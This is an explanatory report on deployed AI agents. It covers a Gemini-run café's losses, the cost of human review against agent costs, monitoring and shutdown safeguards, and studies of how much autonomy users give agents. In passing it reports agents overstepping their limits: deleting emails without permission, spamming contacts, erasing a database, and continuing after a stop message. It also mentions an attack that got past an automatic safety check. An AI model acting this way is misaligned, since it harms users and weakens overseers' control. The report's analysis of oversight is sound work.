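Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April with a budget of $21,000. It got permits, found suppliers and advertised for staff. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May Mona had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought that Mona had no record of an order once it had left the context window.

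Mona also made mistakes unrelated to memory. In its first week of stocking the café, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost as much as or more than the café's sales brought in.

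Two shops are too few to show how good agents are at business, and many new cafés run by people lose money too. But these agents ran for months without a collapse that would force someone to step in. Their failures were mostly small and repetitive, such as ordering napkins again, and the staff were often the ones who noticed.

### Whether people can keep up

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that one run of the vending machine simulation produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person supervising the agent would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours to read all of it, or between one and a half and two and a half years of full-time work.

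A person therefore can't read everything the agent writes. But the same run contains only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 8 to 16 per simulated day. Most of the text is presumably reasoning, and a person could easily check each day's orders, prices and emails. People can sometimes still supervise an agent's actions even when it writes far too much for them to read. A busy coding agent with ten sub-agents is harder to supervise, since its actions alone may be too many to read.

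Checking a random sample doesn't help much with rare errors. Someone who reads 5% of the actions catches about 5% of the errors. For the agent that makes 8.8 serious errors a year, they would catch about one every two years.

Automatic monitoring works better because it can read every action. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. Over 876,000 actions a year, it would raise about 876 false alarms and 8 real ones. A person can check two or three alarms a day instead of 2,400 actions. But fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and people soon stop taking such alarms seriously.

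If someone responds to each alarm within half an hour, the agent takes 50 more actions after an error that the monitor catches and 1,200 after one that it misses. The average is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 165, down from 1,200 with a daily check alone. Missed errors account for 120 of those 165 actions. The calculation also assumes that someone is available to respond at any hour. The alternative is for the agent to pause after an alarm until a person has looked, which gives up some of the benefit of running all night.

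### Limits and shutdown

Other safeguards work whether or not anyone is watching. The simplest is a spending limit. Mona couldn't lose more than its budget, and an agent with a limit of $200 a day can't spend more than $600 over a three-day weekend. But a spending limit doesn't prevent harm that costs no money. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages to contacts. A limit of 20 messages a day would have stopped the agent much sooner, and few people would notice the limit in normal use.

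Tests often limit how long an agent can run. Salle and colleagues stopped their agents after six or ten hours, depending on the task. An agent that has to stop after an hour and start a fresh session gets its full instructions again and rarely reaches compaction. But a time limit doesn't reduce the number of errors if the agent restarts immediately. Twenty-four one-hour sessions contain as many actions as one 24-hour session, and a wrong entry in a memory file passes from each session to the next. The agent also loses any reasoning it didn't save, so short sessions suit recurring checks better than long projects.

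Logs don't prevent errors, but they are needed to tell which of the 1,200 actions after an error need undoing. They should be kept where the agent can't edit them, and outside its context window, because compaction would remove them from there. Ampere.sh's *Cron Jobs & Heartbeats* recommends reading the logs after every change to a schedule or permission. It also suggests starting with jobs that can only read, and requiring approval before a scheduled job sends messages or edits data. Ampere.sh sells OpenClaw hosting, but following this advice costs its customers very little.

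Yue's experience is a good reason to test shutdown in advance. A message such as "stop" goes into the conversation, where the scaffold may hold it until the current turn ends, or the model may read it and continue anyway. Ending the program on the host computer doesn't depend on the model. Yue could do this only because the Mac mini was close enough to run to. The owner of an agent in the cloud can't reach the machine it runs on, so they need a shutdown control that works from a phone, and they need to know that closing the app doesn't stop the agent.

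Stopping the main conversation may not stop all of the agent's work. OpenClaw records sub-agents and isolated scheduled jobs separately from the main session, and any of them might still be running or due to start later. Revoking the agent's credentials also covers these cases, if the owner knows which ones it has. A realistic test is to start a harmless job that renames a file every minute, stop it from a phone, and check the next morning that the renaming ended when it should have.

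## Why organisations deploy agents: cost, returns and competition

Organisations deploy agents mainly because they expect the work to cost less, or finish sooner, than it would with people. Checking the results reduces those savings, which gives organisations a reason to check less.

### When an agent is cheaper than a person

The price of one run is a poor guide to what a finished task costs, because some runs fail and someone has to find out which. If a reviewer catches every failure and the agent then tries again, the average cost is

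expected cost per finished task = (run cost + review cost) / success rate

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $80 an hour, which costs $160. Each attempt by an agent costs $5 to run and $20 to review, and half the attempts succeed. The company needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $50. If only 15% of attempts succeed, it needs almost seven attempts, the cost rises to $167, and the person is cheaper.

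The rule assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but agents often fail the same task every time. If a company instead passes each failed task to a person, the average cost is $25 + 0.5 × $160 = $105 at 50% success, and $161 at 15%. The saving is smaller, but either way the agent is worth trying only if its success rate is above 25/160, or about 16%.

Longer tasks are harder to justify. *On economics of A(S)I agents* applies Ord's half-life model to the cost per successful outcome, which then rises exponentially with task length while human cost rises in a straight line. If the agent in the example has a half-life of two hours, and its run and review costs grow in proportion to the task, the comparison looks like this:

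| Human time | Success rate | Agent's cost per finished task | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $50 | $160 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $200 | $320 |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | $600 | $480 |

The agent stops being worthwhile for tasks longer than about 5.4 hours. An update to the post uses the Weibull curve instead, which makes costs rise more gently. With k = 0.6, the limit in this example rises to about ten hours. A better agent also raises the limit, since doubling the half-life doubles the length of task for which the agent is worthwhile.

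### What happens when nobody checks

Without review, the same agent seems to cost $5 per two-hour task. Half of its results are still wrong, and the company no longer knows which ones. If each wrong result costs $200 to whoever relies on it, the expected damage is $100 per task, which brings the true cost to $105. If customers or another department bear the damage, the team that runs the agent sees only the $5 cost.

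Leaving review out of the formula also makes agents look suitable for much longer tasks. The break-even point moves from 5.4 hours to ten hours, where only one attempt in 32 succeeds. That one success is useful only if the organisation can recognise it. Automatic tests can sometimes identify it cheaply, which is another reason agents came to software first.

As models get cheaper, review makes up a larger share of the cost of a task. If the run cost falls from $5 to $0.50, the cost of a finished task only falls from $50 to $41. Halving review time instead would bring it down to $30. *On economics of A(S)I agents* argues that human verification already costs more than computation on complex tasks. A manager who wants further savings will therefore look to cut human review.

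In open-source software, a contributor submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. The contributor and the maintainers often don't share an employer. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Few respondents rejected these on principle, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls to reviewers when these are missing "reviewability debt". They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people.

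The same thing can happen inside a company. Scientific American mentions engineers who end up helping co-workers finish software that an AI system wrote for them.

Reviewers are also looking at less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in open-source AI projects. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. Among the heaviest users of automation, it fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. These users had always had less review than others.

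### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. Less than two years later, Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly beat its score on a test of general knowledge for $0.18 per million, according to Epoch AI. Across several tests, the price of matching an older model fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. But an agent that reasons at length uses more tokens, which can cancel out much of the saving.

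Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) allows for this by looking at the cost of getting the work done, which it estimates very roughly is falling 5- to 10-fold each year. For example, in April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

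In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The savings come from smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and better chips. Epoch AI warns that the small models tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so prices may be falling more slowly for real work.

The market research company Gartner (2026) makes a forecast that sounds much more cautious. It expects a trillion-parameter model to cost providers over 90% less to run in 2030 than in 2025, or an average of at least 37% less each year. Most of the difference is probably because the two forecasts measure different things. Gartner's figure is for a model of fixed size, so it leaves out the saving from using a small model for work that previously needed a large one. Gartner also expects providers to keep part of the saving instead of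 passing it all on to business customers.

Total spending can still rise, because

spending = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per task × number of tasks

According to Gartner, agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Suppose the price per token falls tenfold, but a company replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses 15 times as many tokens, runs it twice on each task, and gives it three times as many tasks. Its bill increases ninefold. Companies also tend to switch to better models as they come out, so few benefit fully from the falling price of a given level of ability.

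### Whether longer tasks cost more than people

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord raised the possibility that agents were achieving longer time horizons by spending more and more. Ord used METR's data to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's figure for a human engineer. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord cautioned that the prices for OpenAI's models were METR's estimates and could be several times too high.

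*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, a reply to Ord, used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. The best agents completed tasks near their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

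The two disagree mainly because Ord calculated hourly cost by taking the budget per task that a model needed to reach a given time horizon and dividing it by that horizon. But a model's horizon partly reflects its successes on much longer tasks, so the budget has to cover a four-hour task even when the horizon is only 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours actually had a median cost of $1.29.

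The reply seems right, although its 3% figure covers only successful runs, which may cost less than failed ones. Counting failures made little difference for most models but raised the costs of o1 and o3. Neither analysis includes the cost of review, which is almost zero for METR because its scoring is automatic. Three percent of $160 is about $5, so the run cost in the earlier example is realistic. A company whose tasks can't be checked automatically could easily spend more on review than on the agent.

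### What OpenAI spends on its own agents

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively.

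Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The heaviest users run many agents at once. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June, equivalent to seven or eight agents each working for eight hours.

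Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's spending stayed at around $150 a day into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase came from a more capable model rather than a fall in price.

Running time and spending measure effort rather than results, since an agent that fails for three hours adds to both. OpenAI also has some evidence of results. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, though available computing power had also grown. Fewer researchers asked for help in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with problems.

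OpenAI is an unusual customer because it makes the product and doesn't pay the list price. Its figures are more useful for showing how much work people will give agents when they hardly have to consider the cost.

### What companies get for the money

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

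AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold, because the method can't detect benefits that reached everyone at the same time, such as automatic code review.

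The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Heavy users produced about three times as much after nine months, while light users gained nothing. The increase was also much clearer in newer projects than in older ones.

At one company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company could still save substantially on each pull request. At $80 an hour, a developer costs about $12,800 a month, and a pull request cost roughly $600 before the increase and $310 after it, including tokens. If AI raised output only 1.5-fold, the later cost would be about $430. Token spending is still small compared with a developer's salary, which helps explain why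 a company would tolerate a 20-fold rise in the bill.

This calculation treats every pull request as equally good, but human review became less common at the company. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

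The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was also close to an ideal case, with many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so most companies should probably expect smaller gains.

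More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
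| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In other words, a 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with equal weights, one stage of the work looks like this:

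output = (½ X^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the amount of AI-assisted work that reaches the stage, and H is the human effort available there. Both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if X became infinite, output would be only 26% above its starting level. Once X reaches 2.8, a better coding agent therefore adds almost nothing to output unless people do more of the remaining work or hand it over to agents too.

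The pull requests that He and colleagues counted are in the middle of this chain, so doubling them may have produced a much smaller increase in finished features. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. The new apps might be poor, or users might need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

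Reports on companies' returns differ. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80% of more than 500 technical leaders said their investments in agents were already producing measurable returns. Anthropic sells agents, and it surveyed people who often choose or run them. The ICO, citing McKinsey, reports that many organisations have adopted generative AI in general, but that it seems to have created little value. Both accounts could be true. A team that saves ten hours a week has a measurable return, but the company's profit stays the same if it pays the same salaries and sells no more than before.

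Saving time can be worth more to an organisation than saving wages. Anthropic reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time needed to produce clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, although people still have to review them, so the whole process takes longer. A delay in bringing a drug to market can cost up to $15 million a day in potential revenue. At that price, an agent that brought the drug to market a day sooner would be worth using even if it cost far more than the writers.

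### Pressure from suppliers and rivals

AI companies earn more when customers move from chatbots to agents, because agents use more tokens. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* presents usage-based pricing as a way for customers to spend more as they find more value. It also argues that better models make new work worth doing, such as fixing a process that used to take too much of a specialist's time. This seems plausible, because at $50 a task instead of $160, a company can afford work that it would never have paid a person to do, so an agent doing that work doesn't replace anyone.

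Suppliers also have large computing bills. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ICO cites a projection that keeping up with demand for AI will take $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030. A company that has committed to a data centre must pay for it whether or not customers use it, so it has a strong reason to find uses for it.

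OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing capacity rarely stays idle. After the company placed extra security restrictions on its Astra models, the computing power they received for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Restricting one powerful model may therefore shift work to other models more than it reduces the total.

Cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, add to the competitive pressure on suppliers. Anyone can download these models and run them on rented machines, so a supplier that raises its prices or adds unpopular restrictions risks losing customers. Open-weight models also make agents affordable to companies that wouldn't pay for the best models.

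Among customers, the pressure to use agents often comes from senior management. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Policies like these reward people for using agents, whether or not the cost rule favours it for a particular task.

Competition can also push firms to check their agents' work less. Suppose two firms sell the same service, and one stops checking. Its costs fall immediately, while its customers may take months to discover the errors. The other firm then has to accept a lower profit, persuade customers to pay for checking they can't see, or stop checking as well. This pressure is weaker where errors are obvious or the firm has to pay for them.

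Governments have encouraged adoption too. The ICO lists national plans from Britain, the United States and China, all published in 2025 and focused on innovation and growth. It also counts "fear of missing out" among the causes of adoption. In the first half of 2025, investors put about $2.8 billion into start-ups that make agents. Some older products became "agents" only because vendors renamed them.

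### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

Gartner has predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by 2027. According to the ICO, Gartner cited unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, and thought hype was leading organisations to overlook the cost and difficulty of deployment.

The cost rule shows how a promising trial could end this way. A company might test an agent on tidy tasks, with an expert at hand, and see it succeed half the time. If it succeeds on only 15% of ordinary work, the agent costs more than the staff it was meant to help. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of technical leaders named integration with existing systems as a main obstacle, and 43% named implementation costs.

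As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether the forecast was right. The growth in spending and use since 2025 doesn't refute it, because growth in the successful projects can outweigh the cancellations. If a company cancels 40 of its 100 projects and triples its use of the other 60, it ends up with 80% more agent work. A high cancellation rate also wouldn't prove that agents don't work, because companies abandon plenty of ordinary software projects, and some of the cancelled "agents" will be chatbots that were relabelled as agents.

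Anyone counting cancellations would also need to separate trials from agents already doing real work. Ending a trial on copied data is easy and may be a sign of good judgement. A project that has run for a year takes more care to end, since somebody has to make sure its agents have stopped.

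## How much freedom agents are given in use

"Adoption" can mean that people have tried an agent, use one regularly, or trust one to act alone. A company that uses agents every day may still have someone approve every action the agents take. Surveys mostly measure trial and regular use, but the risk from an agent depends more on how far people trust it to act alone.

### What usage surveys count

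Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. Both surveys can be right because the Census Bureau counts businesses instead of people, so a large employer counts once however many people work there. Both surveys cover AI in general, including chatbots.

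Estimates of how many people use agents depend heavily on whom researchers study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) counted users of OpenAI's products directly. Over 28 days, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff.

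Agents account for a much larger share of use in the same data when it is measured in tokens. Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for personal accounts and 63.3% for business accounts, because its few users use it heavily. These figures still undercount agents, since ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code.

People have also given Codex bigger jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An automatic classifier estimated these times from the requests, so the figures don't measure whether the agent finished the work or whether anyone watched it work.

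Agents are also used outside programming. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied users of Perplexity's browser, Comet, from July to October 2025. It counted someone as an adopter after a single request in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. Personal use made up 55% of such requests, work 30% and education 16%.

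People who got access on the first day made nine times as many such requests, on average, as those who got it when Comet opened to everyone in October. But the early group had up to 15 weeks to make them, while the October group had about three, which could account for a fivefold difference.

The product also affects how much freedom an agent gets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Comet proceeds on its own once a user starts it, while ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. A person who switches from ChatGPT's agent to Comet may therefore give an agent more freedom without deciding to.

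### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The most detailed evidence on autonomy comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026, which uses two sources. Claude Code provides complete sessions, so Anthropic can measure how long the agent worked and when the user stepped in, but it is a single product that people use mostly for programming. The public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents on Claude, covers many more kinds of work. However, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls there, because it cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same session.

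In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

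Outside data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. But some of the longest runs in Jellyfish's data were mostly spent waiting, for example for automated tests to finish, so a long run doesn't always mean the agent made many decisions alone.

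Users of Anthropic's Claude Code gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%. The two teams studied different users and may have counted questions differently.

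Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from the public API. It labelled 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a human involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share with a human involved was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The 73% is an upper limit because Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

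If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour does something irreversible about every 75 minutes. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks those actions, which the published figures don't show. If people were as likely to be involved in irreversible actions as in others, about 0.2% of all actions would be both irreversible and unsupervised, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

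The study covers only one provider, and it relies on Claude's labels because privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. It is also hard to judge the setting from a single tool call. An apparent financial trade may be a simulation, and a person may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Agents that make many calls have more weight in the sample, which helps explain why software engineering made up almost half of it.

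### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls deployment overhang. Its evidence includes the length of the longest turns, which grew steadily and didn't jump each time a new model came out. This suggests that some of the growth came from users' trust and improvements to the product. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

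Comparing the longest turns with time horizons is less convincing, and Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours of human work, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes of the agent's own time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes covers three and a half hours of human work, which closes most of the gap. An agent also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so whether it can handle them depends on how serious a failure would be. The short median turn is also weak evidence, because many requests don't take longer than 45 seconds.

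If models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, autonomy can rise quickly without a new model. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that auto mode, which includes an automatic safety check, had become the default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anyone on these plans who keeps the default settings now has a more autonomous agent. Pre-release tests of a model can't predict how much freedom people will later give it.

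### Agents that stop after a few steps

Businesses that build agents for others to use seem to give the agents much less freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Eighty-six survey responses described systems in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

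The 68% is based on only 60 answers, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers found many participants through AI events and their own professional networks.

The interviews help explain the short runs. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set out the main sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each part by itself but can't change the order. Another team let its agent write bug reports but not change the live system. The developers' biggest problem was making their agents reliable, and they gave up some capability to do so. Many of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents that choose their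 own steps.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures agents' freedom by who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. According to an automatic classifier, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

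Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. A typical prompt from a novice in the subject led to five actions, while one from an expert led to 12, perhaps because experts give instructions that an agent can follow for longer.

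This division of work is reassuring about unwanted goals, since people mostly decide what the agent is trying to achieve. It is less reassuring about mistakes, because decisions such as deleting a file are usually part of execution. For example, Jason Lemkin was in charge of the plan when Replit's agent erased the database.

The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Its figures on turn length, approvals and interruptions come from interactive sessions too. Both sets of results therefore exclude agents that start on a schedule with nobody present, and these agents probably have the most freedom.

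### Why the studies give different pictures

The studies look at different people, at different times, and count different things:

| Study | Period | Whose agents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | April to November 2025 | Businesses' deployed systems | Systems |
| Yang and colleagues | July to October 2025 | Users of one browser | Users and requests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code users and API customers | Turns, sessions and tool calls |
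| Anthropic, June 2026 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Interactive Claude Code users | Sessions, decisions and actions |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | Open-source developers who shared their sessions | Turns and lines of code |

A programmer who uses Claude Code can usually see what it has done and undo it. People who use a bank's or hospital's agent often can't, so its developers have good reason to set tighter limits. Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, before the models of 2026 came out, so a repeat of their survey might well find longer runs.

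How much freedom agents appear to have can depend heavily on whether one counts agents or actions. Suppose a company has nine agents that stop after five actions each and one that takes 1,000. Then 90% of its agents stop almost immediately, but the other one takes 96% of all the actions. Counting actions is more useful for estimating harm, because something can go wrong with each action.

None of these studies is representative of agents worldwide. Stein points out that research on how people use agents focuses on US-based platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones.

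### Whether people have stopped checking

Anthropic suggests that rising auto-approval reflects a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience, although it could also mean that they stop supervising them. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns fits Anthropic's explanation.

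However, the same interruption rate could also arise if people ignored the sessions they auto-approved. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt them, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is still 0.6 × 15% = 9%.

People also seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. But someone watching for a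 bad approach could easily miss an agent reading a file of passwords, which may leave no trace in the finished code.

More worryingly, Wu and colleagues' survey also found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely, and the researchers found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so these figures may be too high or too low, but they don't suggest that developers are carefully moving from approving actions to monitoring them.

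On the other hand, manual approval may never have provided much protection. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. A test described by the software vendor Hyrax is better evidence. People caught only 143 of 1,053 disguised dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automatic check caught 89%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

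People pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. A plan is longer than a permission prompt, but there are fewer plans and each one affects more of the work. This is another reason to require approval only for the few actions that are hard to reverse.

Some supervision has therefore moved from people to software. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But the company has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, and Johann Rehberger's targeted attack got past the automatic check in most attempts. Users may also have little choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that people often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and letting a language model decide, with limited control over its decisions.

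The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. People who sit with a coding agent are still involved in its work. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of all prompts, even when it wrote nearly all the code. But they seem to check its results much more than its actions. That works well for a bug in a draft, which they can fix before anyone uses it, but it comes too late for a deleted database or an email sent to the wrong person.

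### What data would decide

Anthropic could start by reporting interruptions separately for sessions with and without auto-approval. If experienced users are monitoring their agents, they should interrupt auto-approved sessions at least as often as others, because they had no earlier chance to object. If they have stopped supervising, they should interrupt those sessions less often, and the rate should keep falling as they gain experience. Anthropic would need to track the same people over time, since those who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who stop after 20.

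Jellyfish classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, but we can't tell from this whether anyone was watching. It defined a turn as the time between two human inputs, so long turns will almost always appear unsupervised, even if someone watches throughout without giving any input.

Researchers could measure supervision more directly with an experiment in which, with users' consent, an agent occasionally tries a harmless but clearly forbidden action, such as opening a dummy password file. They would record how often users noticed, and how many more actions the agent took before they did. Comparing new and experienced users, with and without auto-approval, would show whether watching an agent protects people as well as approving its actions does.

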